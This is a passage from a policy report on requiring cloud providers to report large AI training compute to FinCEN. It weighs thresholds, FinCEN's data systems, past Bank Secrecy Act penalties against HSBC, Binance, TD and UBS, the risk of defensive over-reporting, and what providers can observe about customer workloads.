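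The definition of reportable computing would need a threshold, a period and a rule for combining accounts. Congress could set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP within 12 months, counted across all customers under common ownership or control. A 12-month period would cover a developer who stretched a job slightly beyond the three months that the Chamber of Commerce suggested. The amendment would also have to create a duty to report computing above the threshold, separate from the existing sections on cash and suspicious transactions. Without that duty, the Treasury would again have to argue that every large run is suspicious.

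Congress would probably want to let the Treasury adjust the threshold as technology changes, but it should specify the grounds for doing so. The company that challenged the real-estate rule in Texas argued that if the Act did authorise the rule, Congress had given away too much of its own power. The court did not need to decide that question, but a later court might. Congress could follow the antiquities amendment, which required the Treasury to consider factors such as the size of the businesses, the need for thresholds and possible exemptions.

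A purpose clause would add to section 5311 the aim of identifying AI development that could seriously threaten public safety or national security. To make the virus company reportable, Congress would also have to extend section 5318(g)(1) beyond possible violations of law, for example to "a serious risk to public safety of a kind that the Secretary defines by regulation", and give providers the same legal protection for those reports.

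The antiquities amendment also shows that waiting for rules can delay a new entry for years. Congress gave the Treasury 360 days from January 1, 2021 to propose rules, and the entry could not take effect until the rules were final. More than five years later, it was still not in force. An amendment for cloud providers could avoid this delay by setting the first threshold and a starting date in the statute, so that the reporting duty would begin even if the Treasury's rules were late.

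## What FinCEN's data systems could do with reports about computing

If Congress required cloud providers to report to FinCEN, their reports would join a collection made up mostly of reports on cash transactions. About 335,000 banks, casinos and other filers submitted nearly 29 million reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three-quarters of these were currency transaction reports (CTRs).

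FinCEN handles these reports with a small staff. The table's figures for staff, in full-time equivalents, and appropriations come from FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

| Fiscal year | SARs | CTRs | Staff | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million | 286 | $190.2 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million | 274 | $190.2 million |
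| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million | 271 | $190.2 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million | 259 | $190.2 million |

Congress reduced FinCEN's appropriation to $185.2 million for 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $210.2 million and 42 more positions to work on deregulation, stablecoins, fraud and other subjects, but not AI computing. A few dozen reports about computing a year would add almost nothing to the volume of reports FinCEN receives, but FinCEN would need someone who could understand them.

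### From filing to search

Reports arrive through FinCEN's electronic filing system and go into a database, which authorised users search on a website called BSA Portal. They can enter a name, identification number or address, or upload a list of them, and then filter the results. In fiscal 2025, users at 464 federal, state and local agencies ran 2.52 million searches this way. FinCEN introduced the current software in 2024, and the share of users satisfied with the search system fell from 81% in 2023 to 74% in 2024.

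Uploading a list would make it easier for the Commerce Department to check large compute customers against the bank reports, because one search could cover them all.

Some federal agencies also download the data into their own systems, where they ran another 61.4 million searches, about 96% of the total. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) explains that agencies with especially sensitive missions, such as counterterrorism, use these copies to develop their own tools. An agency could set up an automatic alert for any new report that names a person it is investigating. If BIS had a copy that included compute reports, it could compare them with bank reports and the licence applications it receives.

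Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an investigator with credible evidence that someone is involved in terrorism or money laundering can also have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for that person. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and institutions gave 64,259 positive replies. If cloud providers also received these requests, an agent who discovered a front company could find out which providers rented chips to it. But evading export controls is not in itself terrorism or money laundering, so Congress would probably need to widen the grounds for requests.

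Section 314(b) lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information with one another. More than 7,200 had registered in fiscal 2025. In FinCEN's figures, the number of SARs that mentioned this sharing rose from 48,223 in fiscal 2024 to more than 65,480 in fiscal 2025. Similar sharing could help cloud providers find customers who split a training run across several of them, a problem that Egan and Heim wanted to solve through cooperation. But Section 314(b) covers only money laundering and terrorism, so two providers that wanted to add up a customer's chip-hours would need a new permission.

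FinCEN gets information from abroad through the Egmont Group, which now has 182 member units. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units, sent 1,115 responses and made 539 requests of its own. It could ask a foreign unit about the trading firm that paid the deposit for Harrow Lane Research, the invented start-up. The foreign unit might have bank reports on the firm, but it probably wouldn't know about any chips the firm rented locally unless its country also required cloud providers to report.

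### How often investigators use the reports

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined the 167 million CTRs that institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in those years. By the end of the period, they had accessed only 7.6% of the reports from 2014, which had been available the longest. For 2023, GAO separately counted access that included the agencies' own copies of the data, and found that they accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports.

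The access records leave out some uses. An investigator can see some of a report's contents on the search results page without opening it. An investigator can also reread a downloaded report or pass it to colleagues, and the portal counts only one access. In other cases, the records overstate how much people read. Users can download up to 5,000 reports in one session, and the system used by the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records an access whenever a CTR appears on a page they load, even if nobody looks at it.

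A low rate is also to be expected of a reference work, because investigators usually search for a suspect's name and most reports are irrelevant to any given case. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access had used CTRs over the previous three years, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Even a search that finds nothing can be informative. The reporting rule can also expose criminals who avoid it, because they often split their deposits and their banks then file SARs about the splitting.

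GAO nevertheless concluded that FinCEN could collect fewer CTRs without making them less useful. About 90% of agencies said they could have used SARs instead, and 64% said they could have done so with similar efficiency. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs every year since 2014.

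The number of reports filed is a poor measure of value too, because it shows how much work banks do, and some of that work is meant to protect them from criticism. Figures on criminal cases can also mislead. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division had a main subject who appeared in at least one BSA report. But CTRs filed in 2023 alone identified nearly 11 million business customers, so many suspects would be in the database whether or not the reports helped to catch them.

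A stricter test is how many cases began with a report. According to the IRS, 11.7% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 began with one. FinCEN's breakdown implies that about 10% of the investigations began with a SAR and about 1% with a CTR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the 11.7% as evidence that the reports are losing value, but mistakenly attributes all of it to SARs.

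The IRS investigates tax and money crimes, so its results are probably better than an agency concerned with computing could expect. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to SARs or CTRs ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for organised drug crime. The FBI figures FinCEN published have no separate line for export controls.

FinCEN also surveys its users. About 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO has found the surveys unreliable.

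This evidence counts against automatic compute reports with a low threshold, because the few important reports would be hard to find among thousands about ordinary customers. It is much weaker evidence against a high threshold, because if 20 customers passed it in a year, one analyst could read every report.

Analysts would have to read reports about computing as they arrived, because a searchable database is most useful to an investigator who already has a name, and nobody may yet suspect a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. The IRS has teams in 94 judicial districts that review SARs. A compute scheme would need a similar team, with at least some members who knew how developers train models.

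### The alerts on export controls

FinCEN's work with BIS is the closest test of whether FinCEN's system can help control computing. The two agencies issued alerts in June 2022 and May 2023 about evasion of the export controls on Russia, then issued the worldwide notice in November 2023. Banks use one key term for Russian cases and another for the rest of the world, so investigators can find either group of reports with a single search.

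In the 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS wrote that the earlier alerts had succeeded in generating suspicious-activity reports, but they gave no numbers. More reports would not prove that the alerts had worked, since the reports might not have led to arrests or stopped any shipments. The notice also identified a group likely to read the reports, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Commerce and Justice Departments set up in February 2023. It had teams in twelve cities, with agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations working alongside a federal prosecutor.

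FinCEN does not seem to have followed the notice with an alert specifically about AI chips. The twelve alerts, notices and analyses it listed for fiscal 2025 covered Iranian oil, Mexican cartels, deepfake fraud and other financial crimes, but not AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) lists FinCEN's publications from July to September 2026, which dealt with fraud in student aid, digital assets and health care. BIS published its own guidance on the diversion of AI chips in May 2025. In it, BIS warned companies about buyers who use intermediaries in third countries, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

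Prosecutors have since brought cases of this kind. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which disrupted a group that had sent AI chips worth at least $160 million to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Alvarez & Marsal. In March 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with using a front company in Thailand to buy controlled chips for China.

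It is unclear whether bank reports helped in either case. The public record might not show it even if they had, because SARs are confidential and officials at four agencies told GAO that they do not mention CTRs in court records or warrants. The cases are evidence that front companies are a real problem, but they do not show whether FinCEN's alerts help find them.

Banks would also find it harder to detect suspicious cloud rentals than chip smuggling. A smuggler may pay an unfamiliar electronics dealer or offer far more than the market price, which is another of the notice's warning signs. A customer who rents the same chips may pay a monthly bill to Amazon or Microsoft, as thousands of honest companies do, so the cloud provider would usually have to notice the problem first.

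### Shell companies after the August 2026 rule

A front company is easier to expose if the government has a record of its owner. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was meant to create such records by requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The August 2026 rule ended that duty for companies formed in the United States, and FinCEN plans to delete the data it already has on them.

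A company formed abroad must still report its foreign owners within 30 days of learning that its registration to do business in a US state has taken effect. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that a foreign owner can avoid this by forming a company in the United States instead. Commenters had suggested a narrower exemption that would still make American shell companies with foreign owners report, but the Treasury decided the benefit was not worth the burden.

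Suppose the developer who split an order for 4,000 chips among ten companies is Chinese and forms them all in Delaware. With complete ownership data, an investigator might have found the same person behind all ten. FinCEN will now receive no ownership reports from any of them, so the cloud provider would have to ask each company who owns it. A developer who had formed ten companies to split an order would probably lie.

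The Treasury defended the exemption partly by arguing that banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. That helps somewhat if the ten companies have American bank accounts, though the bank keeps the information and an investigator has to request it. It may not help if a foreign firm pays the bills from an account abroad, as in the Harrow Lane example.

Even before the final rule, investigators made little use of the database. FinCEN gave six federal agencies access in a pilot programme, according to a separate GAO report. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026, and three of the agencies left the pilot. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and its interim rule of March 2025, which had already exempted about 99% of the companies originally required to report.

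The August rule therefore removes a tool that might have become useful, and cloud providers would have to collect ownership information themselves. A compute law could require them to submit it with their reports, which would give FinCEN a small ownership register of large compute customers. The register would be easy to maintain but would contain only what customers had told their providers. It would also miss the ten Delaware companies unless the duty began well below 4,000 chips.

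### Access and leaks

A report on a training run could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service because it might reveal when a developer will start training its next model and how many chips it plans to use. Providers and their customers would want to know who could read the report.

In 2019, about 14,000 users outside FinCEN could search its database of BSA reports directly, and another 35,000 had access through copies held by 11 agencies. Treasury OIG found that FinCEN had begun signing agreements for these copies in 2005 but had not documented its reasons for offering them or its reviews of agencies' requests. FinCEN also had not checked periodically whether the agencies still needed the data.

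FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit* describes some of the other problems the audit found. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, received a copy for more than a decade without a written agreement, until FinCEN cut it off in 2022. FinCEN's records of who had copies were also inconsistent. One listed 13 agencies and another 14, when the true number was 11.

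These are failures of record-keeping, and much of the evidence dates from 2019. FinCEN accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and says it has updated more than 70% of its agreements with other agencies. But cloud customers would have reason to ask for better controls before FinCEN stored their plans in the same system.

SARs have also leaked on a large scale. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series of articles that drew on more than 2,100 SARs. Criminal penalties had not deterred Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, who pleaded guilty earlier that year to conspiring to disclose SARs to a reporter and was later sentenced to six months in prison.

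FinCEN could limit the danger by showing compute reports only to a small group, and it already suppresses certain sensitive records. But the main argument for sending compute reports to FinCEN was that investigators could match them with bank reports, which they could not do if they could not see them. FinCEN could instead let every authorised user see that a compute report on a company exists, but require a request before anyone could read it. Thousands of officials would still see customers' names, but not the size and timing of their projects.

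Secrecy rules would still allow providers to question their customers. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank may ask what a transaction is for or where the money came from, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists. Morrison Foerster interprets this as a sign that regulators want banks to be more open with customers. Cloud providers under the same rules could ask what a large order was for, or tell a customer that suspected fraud had caused a delay.

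### Chips and FLOP in a system for payments

With few changes, FinCEN's system could take in reports about computing and match their names, addresses and payments with those in bank reports. Recording quantities of computing would take more work, because the existing forms record sums of money.

FinCEN has experience adding forms and fields. It planned to finish a system for its new real-estate reports in early 2026, around the time a court struck down the rule requiring them. It also expanded the CTR form when it redesigned the database for electronic filing, which became mandatory in 2013. The form now has 57 fields, including some that FinCEN added because investigators said they would be useful.

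GAO's survey suggests that a form for reporting compute should not have too many fields. About 75% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the customer's industry code, and filers had supplied it in only 41% of recent currency transaction reports. A compute form could easily end up with similar fields, such as the model's intended use or safety test results. The most useful fields would be those a provider can complete from its own records: type and number of chips, hours of use, location of the data centre, and estimated total FLOP.

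Until FinCEN created such a form, providers would have to put these figures in the narrative of a SAR or in the attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's one-megabyte limit is enough for daily totals but not for detailed records. A list of what each of Harrow Lane's 4,000 chips did on each of 90 days would have 360,000 lines and, even at ten characters a line, would take up 3.6 megabytes.

Proper fields would let FinCEN add up a customer's use across several providers, but only if each provider had filed a report. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer performs 6 × 10²⁴ at each of two providers. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, but neither provider has to file an automatic report, so FinCEN has no reports to combine. FinCEN could catch this developer by requiring reports at a lower level, for example a tenth of the threshold, and reserving the full checks for customers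 whose combined total passed the full threshold. That would bring in more reports about ordinary customers, though still very few compared with 21.5 million CTRs.

FinCEN also planned to introduce an AI tool for outside users between July and September 2026 that would search SAR narratives by meaning. An investigator could use it to look for descriptions of unexplained chip orders, even if the provider had forgotten the key term or used different words. It would help find similar cases, but its results would depend on how well the provider had understood and described its customer's activity.

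## What large penalties have achieved under the Bank Secrecy Act

FinCEN can search only the reports that companies file, and the Bank Secrecy Act relies largely on penalties to make companies file. The clearest change in behaviour followed a fine of $500,000, although the largest penalties now reach billions of dollars.

### The Bank of Boston

The Act was weakly enforced for its first fifteen years. In 1981, GAO wrote that nobody knew how well banks were complying. Examiners' results suggested that fewer than 2% of institutions broke the reporting rules, but studies by the Treasury and the Customs Service suggested that many transactions went unreported. GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985) attributes part of the problem to banking regulators, which put their other work first and had no detailed procedures for checking compliance. By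 the end of 1984, the Treasury had penalised seven institutions, for a total of about $800,000.

In 1982, the Treasury found a discrepancy in Massachusetts between the cash building up at regional offices of the Federal Reserve and the cash that local banks had reported, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). This led federal prosecutors to investigate the state's banks, including the Bank of Boston, which pleaded guilty in February 1985 to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was a record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*.

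GAO published the number of currency transaction reports (CTRs) that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received each month:

| Month | CTRs received |
|---|---|
| Average month in 1984 | 59,000 |
| January 1985 | 68,000 |
| February 1985 | 63,000 |
| April 1985 | 127,000 |
| August 1985 | 184,000 |
| December 1985 | 255,000 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders* reported that auditors at many other banks were re-examining the books. Seafirst, a Seattle bank, had reported its cash dealings with Canada to Customs but not to the IRS, and it began an internal review after the Bank of Boston fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seafirst Bank Fined $697,000 in U.S. Probe*. The Treasury opened 76 civil reviews in 1985, mostly of institutions that had come forward themselves, and fined 11 of them a total of $5.1 million that year. In early 1986 it fined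 Bank of America $4.75 million, the largest civil penalty under the Act at the time.

GAO did not test whether enforcement caused the rise in reporting, but Treasury and IRS officials believed it had, and the timing supports their view. Filings had doubled by April, before the Treasury imposed its first civil penalties of the year in June, so publicity around the Boston case is the most likely explanation for the early rise. The later penalties probably helped sustain it.

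More reports did not immediately help investigators. The IRS data centre in Detroit could process about 60,000 CTRs a month. Its backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986, when investigators still could not search for reports received after the previous October. The centre cleared the backlog in May.

Penalties also could not fix a gap in the law. Two federal appeals courts had ruled that customers could legally split cash transactions to stay below $10,000, while a third had upheld convictions for it. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986.

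Egan and Heim cite the Boston case in support of early penalties. The case is a good precedent for automatic reports above a compute threshold, because a cloud provider that had failed to file them could go back through its billing records, as banks went back through their cash records. It is a weaker precedent for suspicious-activity reports (SARs), which require staff, software and judgment.

### HSBC, 2012

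HSBC's American bank rated Mexico at its lowest level of risk from 2002 to 2009 and did not review most wire transfers from countries it considered low-risk. According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, the bank therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC Mexico between 2006 and 2009. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank.

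FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) gives other examples. Several people bought more than $290 million of traveller's cheques from a Russian bank over several years. The cheques had consecutive numbers and the same illegible signature. They arrived at HSBC in batches worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, payable to about 30 customers of a Japanese bank. In 2008, after lowering one country's risk rating, HSBC dismissed more than 4,000 alerts without examining them. It later reviewed alerts it had dismissed or left waiting, and filed hundreds of SARs more than a year after the transactions. A compute report filed that late would do little to stop a 90-day training run.

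The government knew about many of these weaknesses for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised the bank, sent the bank's board 83 warnings about money-laundering controls between 2005 and 2009, and in 2010 it ordered the bank to improve them. In a separate investigation that began in 2008, federal agents found that drug traffickers were depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash at HSBC Mexico every day.

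In December 2012, HSBC entered a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, which filed criminal charges but agreed to drop them if the bank met the agreement's conditions for five years. HSBC accepted an outside monitor for that period. According to a speech by Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer, it also replaced virtually all of its senior management and took back bonuses from some of its most senior American compliance officers.

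The Justice Department dropped the charges in December 2017 and did not prosecute any HSBC employee for the failures. In 2016, the Republican staff of a House committee reported that senior Justice officials had rejected a recommendation to seek a conviction, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. The FinCEN Files, the 2020 articles based on leaked SARs, reported that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme while the monitor was in place. The reporters found that HSBC already knew of concerns about the scheme, though one case does not prove that the reforms failed.

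### Binance, 2023

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, served American customers from 2017 without registering with FinCEN. It never filed a SAR with FinCEN, which later identified more than 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported, some connected with ransomware and terrorist groups. According to press reports, the Justice Department began investigating in 2018. Prosecutors later used internal messages in which employees discussed how to keep valuable American customers while appearing to exclude them.

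Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023. It agreed to leave the American market completely and to accept a monitor for the Justice Department for three years and another for FinCEN for five. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, resigned, and served four months in prison in 2024.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. That March, he had pardoned BitMEX, another cryptocurrency exchange, and its founders. A court had fined the company $100 million in January for violating the Act. These pardons probably weaken the threat of personal punishment, especially for executives who expect political support.

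It is unclear how much Binance has changed. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in November 2025 that the exchange had received more than $400 million in one year from Huione Group, a Cambodian firm that the Treasury accuses of laundering money for scammers. The monitors were already in place during that period. Receiving such money is not necessarily a violation, since an exchange cannot always stop a customer from sending it cryptocurrency.

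### TD Bank, 2024

The Canadian bank TD kept its U.S. compliance spending roughly flat while its business grew. Prosecutors said its failures lasted from January 2014 to October 2023. From 2018 to April 2024, its automatic monitoring missed 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The man who ran the largest network deposited huge amounts of cash at branches and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. His arrest in 2021 and the other laundering investigations led authorities to the bank's failures.

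TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. It accepted monitors for the Justice Department and FinCEN, and the OCC capped the total assets of its two American banks at about $434 billion. TD then replaced its chief executive, reduced its American assets and planned to spend about $500 million in 2025 on repairing its controls.

TD's failures began about a year after the HSBC settlement and continued for almost a decade, so the largest Bank Secrecy Act settlement of its time did not deter TD. Other banks may have improved their controls after seeing what happened to HSBC, but a list of penalties would not show those improvements.

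### Who supplied the pressure

The amounts in the announcements overlap because agencies often credit a payment to one agency against what the company owes another. The FinCEN figures for Binance and TD in this table come from *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (Mortlock, Mosman and Nelson, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher.

| Company | Total payment | FinCEN's announced penalty | Pressure from other authorities |
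|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | $1.92 billion | $500 million | Criminal charges, the OCC's 2010 order and sanctions claims |
| Binance | About $4.3 billion | $3.4 billion | Criminal convictions of the company and its chief executive |
| TD Bank | About $3.1 billion | $1.3 billion | Criminal conviction and the OCC's limit on growth |

FinCEN's penalty did not increase the amount HSBC paid, because FinCEN and the OCC each announced a $500 million penalty and the Treasury Department accepted a single payment for both. FinCEN's assessment also relied on the Justice Department's investigation. The OCC based its penalty partly on HSBC's failure to comply fully with the 2010 order (OCC, 2012).

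FinCEN contributed more in the Binance case, where no banking regulator supervised the company. A cloud provider would be in a similar position. But prosecutors secured the convictions, because FinCEN cannot bring criminal charges.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN's largest penalty of 2025 appears to have been $37 million against Brink's, which transported large amounts of cash across borders without registering. In a Justice Department case, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $500 million.

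In March 2026, FinCEN imposed an $80 million penalty, then a record for a broker, on Canaccord Genuity. It broke that record in August with a $125 million penalty against UBS Financial Services. According to Mortlock and colleagues, UBS owed $77 million of this to FinCEN and $48 million to three other regulators.

UBS had already settled with FinCEN in 2018 for $14.5 million. Only $5 million of that went to the Treasury, because FinCEN counted the rest as concurrent with other regulators' penalties. UBS promised to replace its system for monitoring foreign-currency transfers, but it did not introduce the new system until March 2021, and mistakes in planning and testing left gaps until 2023. In the meantime, it failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion in total.

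UBS did not tell FinCEN about the continuing failures, which FinCEN learned of from an investigation it opened after a regulator's examination. The 2026 settlement requires an outside firm to search old transfers for anything UBS should have reported and to review UBS's compliance programme. FinCEN will waive up to $15 million of the penalty if UBS completes the review and carries out the recommendations.

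The UBS case is the best evidence of what FinCEN can do without criminal charges. The first settlement, a modest penalty and a promise to fix the problems, had little effect when nobody checked the fixes. The new terms address that lack of checking, but it is too soon to know whether they work.

### When higher penalties make reports less useful

Penalties can also make companies report too much. The economist Előd Takáts analysed this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, first published by the International Monetary Fund in 2007. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about a transaction but cannot be certain whether it is criminal. The government penalises the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. As the penalty rises, the bank reports weaker suspicions, and its reports become less informative. If the penalty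 is high enough, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than it would if the bank reported none.

A simplified version of the bank's decision is to file a report when:

chance of crime × chance that the government discovers it × penalty > cost of a report

Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts. In 20 of them the chance of crime is 50%, in 80 it is 10%, and in the other 900 it is 1%. On average, 27 of the alerts involve crime. A report costs $1,000, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported crime. Investigators have time for only 100 reports. If there are more, they choose 100 at random.

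| Penalty for each missed crime | Reports filed | Criminal transactions among them | Criminal transactions investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $500,000 | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| $5 million | 1,000 | 27 | About 3 |

The first increase in the penalty helps because investigators can still read every report, but the second leads banks to file so many that the useful ones are hard to find. Takáts therefore suggests lower penalties, or a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing without good reason.

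Investigators do better in practice than the last row suggests, because they can search for a name and a bank can explain in the narrative how strong its suspicion is. The model also explains little about automatic reports such as CTRs, although GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) found that the number of CTRs had similarly made analysis difficult, expensive and slow.

The empirical evidence is mixed. Takáts pointed out that American banks filed many more SARs from the late 1990s while the number of money-laundering prosecutions fell. This fits his theory, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001. A 2019 study by Mario Gara and colleagues, published by Italy's financial intelligence unit, tested the question more directly by comparing banks before and after inspections with banks that had not been inspected. The inspected banks filed more reports of both high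 and low quality. Inspections may therefore improve reporting without the flood of reports that Takáts predicts from very high penalties.

A high threshold for computing would largely avoid this problem, because an analyst could still read every report. A duty to report suspicious customers of any size, backed by penalties in the billions, would be much more likely to produce reports like those in the table's last row.

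### The proposed limits on enforcement

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would reduce banks' reasons to file defensively. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the proposed rule distinguishes between establishing a compliance programme and maintaining one. A bank establishes a programme by putting the required controls, staff, training and tests in place, and maintains it by carrying it out "in all material respects". If a bank had established its programme properly, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators could take enforcement action over how the bank maintained it only for a "significant or systemic failure".

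The proposal would still have allowed action against HSBC and TD. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include ignoring repeated warnings because of inadequate resources, and using a monitoring system that misses large volumes of transactions. The limit would mainly protect banks that make isolated mistakes. It would not have protected UBS Financial Services, a broker, because it applies only to banks.

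Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before taking significant action over a bank's programme, and consider any advice the director gave. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described FinCEN as a "gatekeeper" for this kind of enforcement. FinCEN could use the role to make regulators more consistent, or to discourage cases they would otherwise bring.

The proposed change is not yet in force. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals on October 26, 2026. FinCEN plans to allow 12 months between the final rule and its effective date, so the change would take effect in late 2027 at the earliest.

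Penalising only patterns of failure would suit computing less well than banking. It makes sense for banks because a bank with millions of transactions will inevitably miss a few suspicious ones. A cloud provider might have only a handful of customers above the threshold, so a single missed report could concern the most dangerous training run of the year. A compute law could excuse minor errors in a report but still penalise a provider for failing to file one.

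### Paying insiders to report

Outsiders usually struggle to tell when a report is missing. In 1982 the Treasury could compare cash holdings with CTRs, but it has no similar figure for the SARs a bank should have filed. National Law Review notes that SARs describe transactions and do not reveal that managers overruled compliance staff or refused to buy adequate software. Employees know about such decisions, but for decades they had little to gain from telling the government and could lose their careers.

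Congress has since authorised awards of 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If an employee's information had led to the UBS case and FinCEN collected its full $77 million, the award on that amount would be:

10% × $77 million = $7.7 million

30% × $77 million = $23.1 million

On April 1, 2026, FinCEN proposed rules for the whistleblower programme that cover who qualifies, how to apply and how FinCEN would protect an informant's identity. It is unclear how the programme will treat compliance officers, whose job already includes reporting problems, according to National Law Review. FinCEN accepts tips now but will not process or pay awards until the rules are final, and they were not final at the end of November, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026).

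FinCEN's whistleblower awards already cover violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which Commerce based its 2024 cloud proposal. If Commerce finalised reporting rules under that law, a cloud employee who reported violations might qualify for an award without FinCEN becoming the industry's regulator. Such a report could be particularly useful if a sales team had helped a customer divide an order among several companies, since each account might look ordinary from outside.

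### What would deter a large cloud company

Amazon's cloud division had revenue of about $108 billion and an operating profit of about $40 billion in 2024. At that rate, its revenue would cover the UBS penalty in ten hours, TD's total payment in 11 days and Binance's in 15. Its operating profit would cover the Binance payment in about 39 days. A company of this size could pay these large sums without giving up any part of its business.

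A more useful comparison is with the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose a provider knowingly accepts a $17 million order like the one from Harrow Lane Research, the invented start-up, and does not report it. At the profit margin of Amazon's cloud division, about 37%, the order earns roughly $6.3 million. If the provider expects a 5% chance of being caught and cares only about money, the penalty must be at least:

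$6.3 million ÷ 0.05 = $126 million

This is almost exactly what UBS paid. Commerce's 2024 proposal would ordinarily cap the penalty at twice the value of the transaction, or $34 million, which would deter the provider only if its chance of being caught were above about 19%. In this calculation, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty, without giving honest providers the same reason to file defensively.

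Violations might be easier to detect at cloud providers than at banks, at least for automatic reports. The government could compare the number of advanced chips a provider owns with the large training runs it has reported, much as the Treasury compared cash with CTRs in Massachusetts. Examiners could then investigate providers with large differences, though a difference alone would not prove a violation, because providers also use chips for inference and smaller jobs.

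A limit on growth would be a stronger threat than a fine. TD could pay its penalty once, but the OCC's limit restricts its American business until the OCC lifts it. The equivalent for a cloud provider would be a temporary ban on adding advanced chips or accepting new customers above the compute threshold. Competitors in this fast-growing market would take those customers. FinCEN lacks the OCC's power to impose such a limit, and BIS could achieve only part of the effect by refusing licences for chips going to data centres abroad. Congress would have to give a regulator this power over American data centres.

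The government might hesitate to prosecute a large cloud provider or ban it from government contracts. Federal agencies depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for their own computing, so a conviction or ban could disrupt public services. The Justice Department had a similar worry about how prosecuting HSBC would affect the financial system. A threat to restrict only new orders for AI chips would be more credible, because existing customers could continue as before.

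Personal penalties would also avoid the problem. A law could require a named executive to certify that the provider had reported every customer above the threshold, and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false certification. The pardons of Zhao and the BitMEX founders show that a conviction may not last, but an executive would still have to consider the risk of an investigation, a trial and losing their job.

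## Whether a suspicious AI workload can be recognised, and who could judge it

Penalties for missing a suspicious customer make sense only if the provider could have recognised one. That depends partly on what the provider can observe without reading the customer's data. Someone in government must then be able to interpret the provider's report, and FinCEN might struggle to do so even if all the measurements were correct.

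### What a provider can see

A workload is a computing job that a customer runs on rented machines, such as training an AI model or using one to answer questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers know about these jobs, based on interviews and providers' privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
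|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
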